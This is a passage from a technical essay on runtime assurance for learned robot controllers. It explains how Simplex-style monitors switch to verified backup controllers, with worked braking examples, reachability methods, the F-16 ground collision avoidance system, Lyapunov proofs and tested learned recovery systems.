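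The recoverable set depends on the backup controller. Suppose the warehouse robot carries glassware and its backup controller brakes at only 1 m/s² to protect the load. The robot then needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so at 1.5 m from the wall it is outside the recoverable set, even though harder braking could stop it in time. The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some controller could keep the robot safe. The more of this kernel a backup controller covers, the later it can take over.

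### The SOTER switching rule

The decision logic reads the sensors only at intervals, and the learned policy may do anything between two readings. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a switching rule that allows for this. SOTER is a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies an unverified controller, a verified backup and a safe set, and the framework generates the decision logic.

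Every *Δ* seconds, the decision logic applies this rule while the learned policy is in control:

> The system should switch to the backup controller if any sequence of commands could take the machine out of the safe set within the next 2*Δ* seconds.

The rule covers *any* sequence of commands, so it requires only the range of commands the learned policy can send, not a prediction of what the policy will do. For the warehouse robot, that range might be any acceleration up to 1 m/s².

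The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- **Period.** The decision logic runs every *Δ* seconds, and each controller runs at least that often.
- **Outputs.** Both controllers send commands to the same parts of the machine, so that either can replace the other.
- **Backup.** If the backup controller starts anywhere in the safe set, it keeps the machine in that set forever.
- **Return.** The learned policy regains control only in a smaller inner set, from which no sequence of commands could leave the safe set within 2*Δ* seconds.

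Desai and colleagues also require the backup controller to reach the inner set eventually, which matters for returning control but not for safety.

Because of the condition on the backup controller, the safe set has to be the recoverable set or a subset of it in which the backup controller can also keep the robot. The set of all collision-free states is too large, because no backup controller can keep a fast robot from hitting a wall a few centimetres away.

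This is easy to get wrong, because "safe" usually means only that nothing bad has happened. Desai and colleagues themselves use the word loosely in their case study of a drone patrolling a simulated city, describing the safe set as the region that no obstacle occupies. Under a literal reading, a drone flying at full speed one centimetre from a building would be safe.

Desai and colleagues' battery monitor must switch to the backup controller while the drone still has enough charge to land, so that it never runs out in the air. They add the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches to the most it could use in 2*Δ* seconds under any commands. If landing takes 12% and the worst commands could use 1%, the monitor switches when the charge falls below 13%. A rule that only kept the charge above zero would switch at 1%, which is too little to land, and the drone would fall.

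### Why the rule keeps the machine safe

The proof follows one statement through the whole run. Whenever the backup controller is in control, the machine is in the safe set. Whenever the learned policy is in control, no sequence of commands could take the machine out of the safe set within the next *Δ* seconds. The statement must be true at the start. Desai and colleagues then show that if it is true when the decision logic runs, it stays true until the next check. There are four cases:

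- *The backup controller keeps control.* The machine is in the safe set, and the backup controller keeps it there.
- *The backup controller returns control to the learned policy.* This happens only in the inner set, from which nothing could leave the safe set within 2*Δ* seconds. The next check comes after *Δ* seconds, so at every moment before it, at least *Δ* seconds of that protection remain.
- *The learned policy keeps control.* The check has just established that no sequence of commands could leave the safe set within 2*Δ* seconds. Again, at least *Δ* seconds of protection remain at every moment before the next check.
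- *The backup controller takes over from the learned policy.* The check has found a sequence of commands that could leave the safe set within 2*Δ* seconds. However, the statement was true up to this moment, so no sequence could do so within *Δ* seconds. The backup controller runs at least once in that time. It therefore starts while the machine is still in the safe set, and keeps it there.

The last case explains the factor of two. One *Δ* covers the time until the next check, when the decision logic may detect the danger, and the other covers the wait until the backup controller runs.

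As in Sha's sorting example, the proof does not depend on how the unverified part works, apart from the range of its commands. But it depends on the machine's estimate of its own state and on the model that predicts its motion. In their drone case study, Desai and colleagues assume that state estimates are accurate within known bounds, all obstacles are fixed and known in advance, and there is no wind.

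### A braking example

The rule gives the warehouse robot a definite switching distance. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at *a* = 1 m/s² for the full 2*Δ* seconds and the backup controller then brakes at *b* = 2 m/s². The robot must have enough room for both:

*D* = 2*Δv* + ½*a*(2*Δ*)² + (*v* + 2*aΔ*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating. The last is the braking distance from the higher speed. For *v* = 2 m/s, the results are:

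| Time between checks | Distance covered in 2*Δ* | Speed after 2*Δ* | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate braking | 0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| *Δ* = 0.1 s | 0.42 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m | 1.63 m |
| *Δ* = 0.5 s | 2.50 m | 3.0 m/s | 2.25 m | 4.75 m |

Suppose the robot checks every 0.1 seconds and is 1.64 m from the wall, just far enough away to pass the check. The learned policy then accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, the robot is 1.435 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s. The switching distance for that speed is 1.76 m, so the decision logic switches to the backup controller. If the backup controller takes the full 0.1 seconds to start, the robot is by then 1.22 m from the wall and moving at 2.2 m/s. It needs 1.21 m to stop, so it comes to rest 1 cm from the wall.

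The same rule causes a crash if the safe set is wrong. If "safe" means only that the robot has not hit the wall, the rule switches only when the robot is 0.42 m from the wall, the farthest it could travel in 0.2 seconds. The robot then hits the wall at 1.5 m/s or more.

The longer period between checks requires far more room than the extra delay alone would suggest, because the robot has more time to accelerate and the extra speed lengthens its braking distance. With checks every 0.5 seconds, the rule switches 3.75 m before braking becomes necessary, compared with 0.63 m for checks every 0.1 seconds. In a warehouse with aisles 4 m apart, a robot that checks twice a second could rarely use its learned policy at 2 m/s.

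Much of this margin guards against commands that the learned policy may never send. Sha's check needs less room because it tests only the state that the actual command would produce. If the policy commands a steady 2 m/s, the robot covers 0.2 m before the next check and needs 1 m to brake, so the check accepts the command down to 1.2 m from the wall. With checks every 0.5 seconds, the minimum distance is 2 m instead of 4.75 m.

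With the smaller margin, the decision logic must intercept every command before it reaches the motors, and the backup controller must act at once when the logic rejects one. SOTER's rule, by contrast, allows the backup controller to start up to *Δ* seconds after the switch.

### Computing which states are reachable

The warehouse robot has a formula because it moves in a straight line and its backup controller only brakes. For most machines, engineers have to compute the answer with *reachability analysis*, which finds all the states that a machine could reach within a given time. The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so the methods produce a somewhat larger set that certainly contains it. The extra states may cause a needless switch, but the set still includes every dangerous state the machine could reach in that time.

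The simplest approach is to compute the recoverable states before deployment. Engineers divide the possible states into a grid, simulate the backup controller from every grid point, and store which points are recoverable. During operation, the decision logic looks up the current state. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculate how long filling the table would take. A machine whose state has 11 components, with 100 divisions for each, gives 10²² grid points. At one microsecond per simulation, the table would take 317 million years to fill. In one day of computing, engineers could cover only about 10 divisions per component, or one every 36 degrees for an angle. Even a complete table would leave the states between the grid points unchecked.

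An older method replaces the table with a single formula. For machines whose motion follows linear equations, engineers can compute the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the recoverable set, and the decision logic checks whether the current state lies inside it. The check is fast and comes with a proof, but the ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the set. The loss is small for two or three state components but very large for many. The largest ball that fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only about 0.25% of it. The method also excludes any state in which the backup controller would need the motor's full power, because the linear equations no longer hold there.

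Bak and colleagues combine the ellipsoid with a calculation made while the machine runs. The decision logic lets the machine leave the ellipsoid if the backup controller is guaranteed to bring it back without violating a constraint. Once the machine is back, the offline proof applies, so the online calculation only has to cover a short period.

That calculation encloses the possible states in a box and moves the sides of the box outward as fast as the machine could move. The warehouse robot is travelling at 2 m/s and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², so its speed could reach 2.1 m/s within 0.1 seconds. Using this highest speed for the whole step gives a maximum advance of 0.21 m, while the true maximum is 0.205 m. Two steps of 0.05 seconds give 0.2075 m, so halving the step size halves the error.

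The decision logic can therefore start with a coarse answer, then halve the step size and repeat until time runs out. Every answer is conservative, and more computing time only makes it less so. Bak and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum on a cart, whose state has four components. The region in which the complex controller could operate grew by 227% compared with the ellipsoid alone, close to the largest possible gain of 247% estimated from simulations. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) reports that the calculation also ran on small embedded processors, including a type of microcontroller common in simple appliances.

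*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies real-time reachability to one-tenth-scale racing cars with several controllers, including a neural network trained to imitate a driver. Twenty times a second, the decision logic computes where the car could go if the controller's latest command stayed the same. If that region overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a collision-avoidance controller takes over. Online calculation suits this task because the other cars move, and a table made in advance could not include them.

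This check establishes that the car will not collide within a fixed time under the current command. Unlike SOTER's check, it does not establish that the backup controller could still stop the car at the end of that time, so the look-ahead has to be long enough to include braking. At a steady 2 m/s, a look-ahead of 0.4 seconds would let the warehouse robot come within 0.8 m of the wall, where it can no longer stop. The check also relies on Musau and colleagues' assumption that each of the other cars will keep its speed and direction.

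An online calculation has to finish on time. Musau and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program will run. Before each refinement, their software estimates that the next round will take twice as long as the last, and stops if there isn't enough time. They accepted the risk of missing an occasional deadline to get more accurate answers. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, instead set the precision according to the time left, with a proven limit on how long the calculation can take. The smallest such limit on their microcontroller was about 33 milliseconds, which would fit easily within a period of 100 milliseconds but would rule out one of 20 milliseconds.

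The accuracy of these calculations affects how much the learned policy is used. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a wheeled robot whose learned controller follows a path and must stay within a set distance of it. The fallback kept the deviation below 0.9 m as planned, but a larger computed safe region would have let the learned controller run for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) extends the combination of offline and online calculations to Simplex systems with several candidate controllers.

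### Crashes despite a correct switch

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER in 104 hours of simulated flight, during which a drone flew about 1,500 km between random points in a city. A backup controller took over and averted a possible failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the decision logic had switched to the backup controller, but the computer did not run that controller in time for the drone to recover. Desai and colleagues describe the 109 takeovers as successful, so the crashes seem not to be among them. If so, the fallback failed in 34 of 143 switches, or nearly one in four.

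The crashes are consistent with the theorem because the simulation did not meet one of its conditions. Each controller must run at least once every *Δ* seconds, and the last of the proof's four cases depends on this condition. The simulation used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which shares the processor among many programs and may delay any of them.

Even a short delay can make the warehouse robot crash. In the worst case above, it stopped 1 cm from the wall after the backup controller had used its full allowance of 0.1 seconds. If the controller starts another 0.1 seconds late and the robot keeps accelerating, the robot hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. A less aggressive policy that holds a steady 2 m/s would leave 0.24 m to spare, enough to absorb a delay of 0.12 seconds. Because the rule's assumptions are cautious, timing faults can go unnoticed for a long time, until the robot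 approaches the wall fast while the processor is busy.

Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which lets engineers guarantee when a program runs, would have prevented the crashes. This is plausible, since every crash had the same cause, but they left testing it to future work. The switching decision was correct every time, so a more accurate reachability calculation would not have prevented any of the crashes. Verification effort should therefore also go into Sha's requirement that the simple component run on time, which is as important as the proof of what it does when it runs.

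### The F-16's last-moment switch

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in the F-16 has the longest public operational record of a switch of this kind. It overrides a human pilot, so its record is evidence about the timing of the switch and the reliability of the backup manoeuvre, but not about how learned policies fail.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, touches the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the recovery as a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, started at the last instant. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system ends the recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

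The design requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, although it was the system's purpose, because the system can only prevent them if pilots leave it on. Fighter pilots often fly fast and close to the ground on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false takeover would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

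Engineers therefore needed a limit on how early the system could act. They measured the *time available*, which is how long a recovery could be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less time available than that, the takeover is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

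The same measure applies to the warehouse robot. At a steady 2 m/s, the SOTER rule switches about 0.3 seconds before braking becomes necessary if it checks every 0.1 seconds, and almost 1.9 seconds before if it checks every 0.5 seconds. A suitable limit for a warehouse would differ from the one for fighter pilots, but infrequent checks can make a sound safety rule interrupt the robot constantly. The switch must come early enough to preserve the safety guarantee and late enough to be tolerable, and a long interval between checks can make it impossible to meet both requirements.

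Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or, for low-level flying, select a mode with smaller buffers that gives less protection. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or if a component it depends on has failed. Each exception prevents a harmful takeover but also leaves the aircraft without a fallback in that situation.

According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the test programme that ended in 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.2%. However, pilots in service meet conditions that no test programme covers completely.

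The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014 (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin gives the same totals alongside plans for 2020, so the count may be several years old and the true number higher. The Israeli Air Force will now install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is adopting it too.

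These counts of successes omit needless takeovers and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground are preventable, but the laboratory helped develop the system.

A learned policy may be harder to protect against than a pilot. Trained pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, so the F-16 system seldom has to act. A learned policy with a systematic fault could approach the edge of the recoverable set on every run, and even a small chance of failure per switch would add up quickly. If the backup controller fails in 0.2% of switches, a machine that switches once a month will have a failure about every 40 years, while one that switches 20 times a day will have one about every 25 days.

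## What a backup controller can promise

The F-16's recovery manoeuvre keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground and leaves the rest of the flight to the pilot. A backup controller for a learned policy can offer a similarly limited guarantee, or it can guarantee that the subtask will be completed. Stronger guarantees preserve more of the contract, but they are harder to prove and depend on more parts of the machine.

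### Stopping, returning and finishing

The most modest promise a backup controller can make is to stop the machine and keep it safe. The delivery robot can brake and stand still, but some machines need a substitute. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a fixed-wing aircraft flying in a holding circle and a spacecraft coasting in an orbit clear of its neighbour.

A backup controller can also promise to return the machine to a known good state, from which the learned policy can retry the subtask. For the delivery robot, this could be the entry set beside the shelf. A rover that backtracks along its own path offers the same kind of promise. The most ambitious promise is to finish the subtask, usually more slowly than the learned policy would.

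Suppose the robot has covered half of its 40 m route when it gets stuck behind a cart, and the monitor switches to the backup controller after 51 seconds. The contract allows 120 seconds.

| Backup controller | What happens after the switch | Exit set reached by 120 s? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot brakes and waits | No |
| Return | The robot drives 20 m back at 0.4 m/s and reaches the shelf at 101 s | No, a new attempt takes until at least 181 s |
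| Finish | The robot steers round the cart and drives on at 0.3 m/s | Yes, at about 118 s |

All three fallbacks can keep the robot from touching anyone. With the first, the subtask fails unless something else gets the robot moving again in time. The second relies on the learned policy to succeed on another attempt. Only the third can meet the original exit condition by itself.

Even the third fails if it starts too late. If the monitor waits for the schedule alarm at 63 seconds, the same slow drive ends at about 130 seconds. So if a backup controller promises to finish, its recoverable set depends on the time left as well as the robot's position and speed.

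### Proving a return with a Lyapunov function

Engineers often look for a *Lyapunov function* to prove that a controller brings a machine back to a chosen state. MIT's online textbook *Underactuated Robotics* introduces it as a generalisation of energy. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it can never climb higher than its starting energy allows, and it ends up at the bottom. A Lyapunov function *V* plays the same role for a machine as energy does for the marble. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the machine moves.

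Hobbs and colleagues give an example that fits a robot returning to a stopping point. Let *x* be the robot's position in metres, measured from that point, and *v* its velocity in metres per second. Both must stay between −1 and 1. The backup controller sets the acceleration to −*x* − *v*, which pulls the robot towards the point and also slows it down. The Lyapunov function is

*V* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*²

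The position changes at the rate *v* and the velocity at the rate −*x* − *v*. The rate of change of *V* is therefore

(2.4*x* + 0.2*v*)*v* + (0.2*x* + 2.2*v*)(−*x* − *v*) = −0.2*x*² − 2*v*²

This is negative everywhere except at rest on the stopping point, so *V* falls until the robot gets there.

The same calculation gives a set of recoverable states, those with *V* ≤ 1. In this set, the position never exceeds 0.92 m and the speed never exceeds 0.96 m/s, so every state in it respects both limits. Since *V* can only fall, a robot that starts in the set stays in it.

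The motor's acceleration limit may shrink the set that the proof covers. Hobbs and colleagues limit acceleration to 1 m/s², but near the set's edge at *V* = 1 the formula can require about 1.27 m/s². The current proof applies only where the motor can deliver the required acceleration, which is certain for *V* ≤ 0.62. A robot 0.5 m past the point and moving away at 0.4 m/s has *V* ≈ 0.52, so the proof covers it. At 0.6 m/s, *V* is about 0.76 and the proof no longer applies. The robot might still recover, and a separate calculation for a motor at full power could show that it does.

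For machines with more state components, a computer can find the controller and the Lyapunov function together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which was used to design Seto's backup controller for landing an F-16 automatically. Engineers approximate the aircraft's motion by linear equations and write the limits on its state and control surfaces as linear constraints. From these, an optimisation program computes a matrix *P* and the controller's gains, which specify how strongly it reacts to each kind of deviation. The Lyapunov function is *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* now lists all the state components. The recoverable states are those with *V* < 1, and they form the ellipsoid that the decision logic checks during operation.

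The proof applies to the linear equations, which describe a real aircraft well only near the flight conditions the engineers chose. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* notes that, for machines in general, a Lyapunov function can be hard to find and tends to give a region smaller than the true one. The processor also imposes limits, because a controller that is stable when it acts every 10 milliseconds may be unstable when it acts every 50. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore aims to design a separate backup controller for each of several sampling periods, with a rule for switching among them.

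In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested a backup controller on a real pendulum but did not prove that it would always work. They trained a small neural network in simulation to balance a pole on a rotating arm. For the backup controller, they estimated an ellipsoid of recoverable states and simulated recoveries from points on its edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup controller recovered from every point they tried. When they pushed the real pole hard enough for the neural network to start losing control, the backup controller took over and steadied it. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. They also check only the pendulum's current state, although a strict guarantee requires predicting the next one, because a single bad command could carry the pole out of the recoverable set. This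 never happened in their tests.

### Following a plan within a known error

To finish a subtask such as delivering a parcel, a backup controller has to do more than return to a fixed point. It has to follow a route around obstacles that nobody knew about in advance. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) divides this problem between a planner and a tracking controller. The planner uses a crude model of the machine, so it can work out a new route whenever the sensors detect another obstacle. The tracking controller steers the real machine along that route. The machine has inertia that the crude model leaves out, so it cannot follow the route exactly, but *FaSTrack* proves a limit on how far it can stray.

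In the main example, the planner models a car as moving at a constant speed and able to change its turn rate instantly. A more accurate model includes the time the car needs to change its speed and turn rate, and limited disturbances such as wind. Before deployment, a computer solves a pursuit game between the two models. The planner's imaginary car tries to get away, the real car chases it, and the disturbances always push in the worst direction. The greatest distance that can open up between them is the *tracking error bound*. The solution also gives the controller that keeps the real car within this bound.

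The planner then enlarges every obstacle by the bound. Any route that avoids the enlarged obstacles keeps the real car clear of the actual obstacles. The game does not involve a map, so engineers can solve it before they know where the car will drive. If the imaginary car can always outrun the real one, no fixed bound exists, but FaSTrack can still compute a bound that grows by a known amount over time.

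Suppose the delivery robot has a bound of 0.2 m, and its contract requires it to stop within 0.3 m of the desk. If the plan arrives within 0.1 m of the desk after 110 seconds, the robot will then be within 0.3 m, with 10 seconds left to come to rest. With this bound, a plan with a small margin is enough for the robot to meet the contract.

A backup controller does not guarantee that the planner will find a route. For a robot 0.5 m wide, the planner adds a margin of 0.2 m on each side, so it requires a gap of at least 0.9 m between a cart and the wall. If the gap is 0.8 m, the robot would fit, but the planner finds no route through it. The backup controller can then guarantee only something weaker, such as that the robot will stop.

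FaSTrack also lets any controller, including a learned policy, steer the robot while it is well within the bound. The tracking controller has to take over only near the edge, and it can also be learned. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) uses learning to find the tracking controller together with a function that, much like *V*, measures the tracking error. If the function meets a stated mathematical condition, the error bound holds for every allowed plan and disturbance. Verifying the learned controller therefore requires a proof that the condition holds, not just tests.

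### Checking each backup plan as it is made

These proofs all require engineers to analyse the backup controller before deployment. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops that requirement. Its backup controller may be a neural network or any other program, and may make mistakes. While the machine is running, a checker examines each plan the backup controller produces.

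The machine always has a stored sequence of commands that would keep it safe. At each time step:

1. The learned policy proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and continues with its own commands.
3. The checker predicts the result of the whole sequence. If the machine would stay safe forever, the new sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored one remains.
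4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it from the list.

A computer can check "forever" because the last command in the list repeats endlessly. For the delivery robot, a sequence might be "drive forward for 0.1 seconds, then brake, then keep the brakes on". If the checker approves it, the robot drives forward for 0.1 seconds and still has the braking commands in reserve. If the next sequence would make the robot hit the cart, the checker rejects it and the robot brakes.

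A short proof shows that the stored sequence is safe at every step, however badly the two controllers behave. The sequence is safe from the machine's state at the start, and the checker replaces it only with another safe one. After the machine carries out the first command, the remaining commands keep it safe from its new state.

This also removes one cause of failure in a conventional Simplex system. In the SOTER flights, drones crashed because their backup controller ran too late. In Black-Box Simplex, the backup controller or checker can safely miss its deadline because the machine continues with the stored commands. Only the small program that sends those commands has to run on time.

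The safety theorem would hold even if the checker rejected everything, but then the delivery robot would never leave the shelf. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The learned policy keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the backup controller always finds a safe continuation when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. Real backup controllers and checkers will meet the last two conditions only approximately.

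The first case study simulates robots that start on a circle and drive to the opposite side. They must stay at least 1.7 units apart. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately gave the controllers too little computing time. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced a sequence in which two paths crossed. The checker rejected it, and the stored sequence brought all seven to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the checker rejected ten sequences. Every robot still reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

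The checker considers the robots safe forever if their final straight-line paths never cross, but a fast robot can pass dangerously close behind a slow one without crossing its path. Suppose one robot starts at (0, 0) and moves right at 2 units per second, while another starts at (5, 0.1) and moves up at 0.1 units per second. Their paths do not cross, yet after 2.5 seconds they are only 0.35 units apart. Calculating the closest approach of each pair would fix this. The gap caused no violation in the reported runs, but the theorem depends heavily on a correct checker.

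The second case study uses simulated F-16s that fly towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge. The backup controller consists of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers analysed it mostly for two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied it to larger groups. In the Black-Box version, the checker required a separation of 1,500 feet.

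| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the aircraft had to take much larger detours with the neural networks alone. With fifteen, the aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

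The check takes considerable computing power. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system makes a decision every two seconds. It can therefore predict 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft but only about 7 seconds each for fifteen, unless several processors share the work. Prediction is also harder when the model is uncertain. For the seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues calculated all the positions that sensor errors or disturbances could produce, which took about 2 milliseconds. The range of possible positions grows over time because a fixed list of commands does not correct for deviations.

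### Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper

Two related methods also check a backup plan during operation, but build the plan differently. Both rely on a *backup set*, a small region where engineers know how to keep the machine safe. For a ground robot, this can be all collision-free positions where the robot is at rest. A plan is acceptable if it ends in this set and violates no constraint on the way.

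Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the learned policy followed by a fixed backup controller. If the simulated path reaches the backup set, the learned policy takes its step. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The previous check showed that this controller can reach the backup set from the current state. Unlike a stored list of commands, the backup controller can react if the robot drifts off the predicted path.

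gatekeeper allows the normal controller more than one step at a time. It looks for a path that follows the normal plan for as long as possible before turning to the backup controller, and commits to the best valid path it finds. If it later finds no valid replacement, the machine completes the committed path, including the backup part. In this respect it resembles Black-Box Simplex, which also keeps its last approved plan in reserve.

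For the delivery robot, model predictive shielding would check before each step whether the robot could still stop after taking it. gatekeeper might approve the next 5 m of corridor at once, followed by a stop, and extend the path as the robot senses more of the corridor. Both keep the robot safe if the backup plan ends in a stop, but neither guarantees that it will reach its destination.

Hobbs and colleagues explain that predicting the backup path further ahead gives the machine more time to reach the backup set, so more states count as recoverable, but small errors in the measured state or the model may grow along the path. The computer also checks the path only at separate moments, so the machine could briefly violate a constraint between checks. Spacing the checks more closely or adding a margin around each obstacle reduces this risk.

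### Backups with measured success rates

When the task involves cups, cloth or cardboard boxes, engineers can rarely model the physics well enough for such predictions. Some train the backup controller too and measure how often it works.

Tests can yield a numerical bound if they sample the conditions systematically. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the set of states from which a backup policy can recover. It then simulates runs from random states in that set, with random disturbances. The resulting upper bounds on the failure probability range from 0.48% to 1.66%. This is stronger evidence than a few successful demonstrations, but each bound applies to an average over random starts, and a learned policy with a systematic fault might trigger the backup in the same bad state every time.

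*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system for robot arms that have to repair a scene before continuing. In the paper's example, a pencil is caught on the rim of a box, and trying again to close the lid will not help until the robot moves the pencil. A language model practises such repairs in a simulated copy of the workplace and builds a library of recovery skills. A separate recovery policy learns from these exercises and from human demonstrations.

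On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors for problems and selects a recovery skill. After the repair, it compares the scene with images from the start of the task. If it judges the scene workable, the robot returns to its initial pose and the task policy runs again. If the repair fails, a person takes over. The backup is supposed to guarantee a return to a known good state, but the only check on this is the vision-language model's judgment of camera images.

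Liu and colleagues tested four real tasks, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box, with 20 trials of each. Further training raised the task policy's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. Adding the recovery skills raised the number of successes from 62 to 70 in 80 trials, a rate of 87.5%. If the skills had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

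The simulated tests give stronger evidence. In these tests, a recovery program takes over when the task policy stalls or runs out of time, and it may complete the task itself. The combined system succeeded in 78.8% of trials on one benchmark and 64.9% on another, compared with 33.5% and 36.0% for task policies of the same type alone. The program can therefore finish the subtask, which is the most ambitious thing a backup controller could promise, but neither benchmark establishes a set of states from which it always does so.

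AEGIS, from June 2026, leaves the scene as it is. When its early-warning signal crosses a threshold, it switches from a policy with 450 million parameters to one about nine times larger for at least three short blocks of actions. Chen compared this with two controls that used the larger policy about as much but without the signal. The small policy alone failed 646 of the 700 simulated runs in the test.

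| When the larger policy took over | Failures rescued, of 646 | Successes spoiled, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| When the signal gave a warning | 65 | 10 |
| At similar stages of the run, ignoring the signal | 30 | 17 |
| At random steps | 33 | 10 |

The signal doubled the number of rescues, but 581 of the 646 failures remained failures, and switching made nearly one in five of the would-be successes fail. Overall success rose from 7.7% to 15.6%, compared with 36% when the larger policy ran from the start. Choosing a backup for its task performance therefore raises questions about resource use as well as reliability.

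The AEGIS threshold is set for a target false-alarm rate of 10% per step. Chen acknowledges that this gives no guarantee for a whole run, because the steps within a run are not independent. AEGIS and Recova make finishing a task more likely, which a verified emergency stop cannot do. But their success rates were measured on particular robots, objects and simulators, so a designer cannot treat them as minimum success probabilities in a new workplace.

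### When the policy and its backup fail together

The main objection to relying on a backup controller, verified or not, is that it also depends on assumptions, and the event that makes the learned policy fail may make the backup fail too. Abdi and colleagues assume that faults do not alter sensor readings, and both controllers in their design use the same sensors. If a verified controller receives a false distance to the wall, it will brake at the wrong time.

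A backup controller can add much less reliability when it fails for the same reasons as the learned policy. Suppose the policy fails in 5% of runs and the backup fails in 2% of the cases in which it takes over. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1% of runs. But if one-fifth of the policy's failures come from a blinded sensor that the backup also needs, both fail in about 1.1% of runs, eleven times as many. A test that triggers the backup at random moments, with every sensor working, would miss most of this risk.

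Learned backups can share weaknesses in less obvious ways. Recova's task policy and recovery policy start from the same pretrained model, so they may misinterpret the same unfamiliar object. The vision-language model that judges the repair also relies on the robot's cameras.

A similar problem arises when the monitor and the backup controller's proof rely on the same physical model. If the robot brakes less strongly than the model predicts, the monitor switches to the backup controller, but the proof no longer applies because it assumes the predicted braking. Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional control theory also needs an accurate model. That is true, but the proof still can't be relied on when a wet floor weakens the robot's braking.

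Separate sensing is one remedy. On a rover that Nesti and colleagues built, only the learned controller uses the camera. The safe controller and the monitor use a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, so a picture that fools the camera's neural network cannot directly mislead the safe controller. The learned controller also runs on a separate virtual computer from the other two, so a crash or cyberattack there need not stop the backup. But the learned controller uses the LiDAR as well, so a glass door that the laser fails to detect could mislead both controllers and the monitor at once. A touch sensor on the bumper would fail under different conditions, although it would detect the door only on contact.

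Engineers can also widen the error bounds. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes Simplex variants whose backup controllers compensate for limited errors in the model, and another whose recoverable set allows for network delay. For the warehouse robot, allowing for a wet floor might mean assuming a braking rate of 1 m/s² instead of 2. At 2 m/s, with a check every 0.1 seconds, the switching distance grows from 1.63 m to 2.84 m. The robot then has to switch to its backup controller earlier than necessary on dry floors, and the guarantee still fails if a patch of oil reduces its braking rate to 0.5 m/s².

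A third remedy is to promise only a safe stop instead of a finished drive. Stopping the delivery robot requires only its brakes, a floor with enough grip and enough clear space ahead, while finishing the drive requires it to know its position, find a clear route and keep hold of the parcel. A designer can therefore arrange backups in layers. If the LiDAR fails during the slow drive to the desk, a simpler controller cuts the motor and applies the brakes without using distance readings. The drive must always leave enough clear space for that stop, since the robot can't measure the space once the LiDAR has failed.

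## Safety and deadlines across several components

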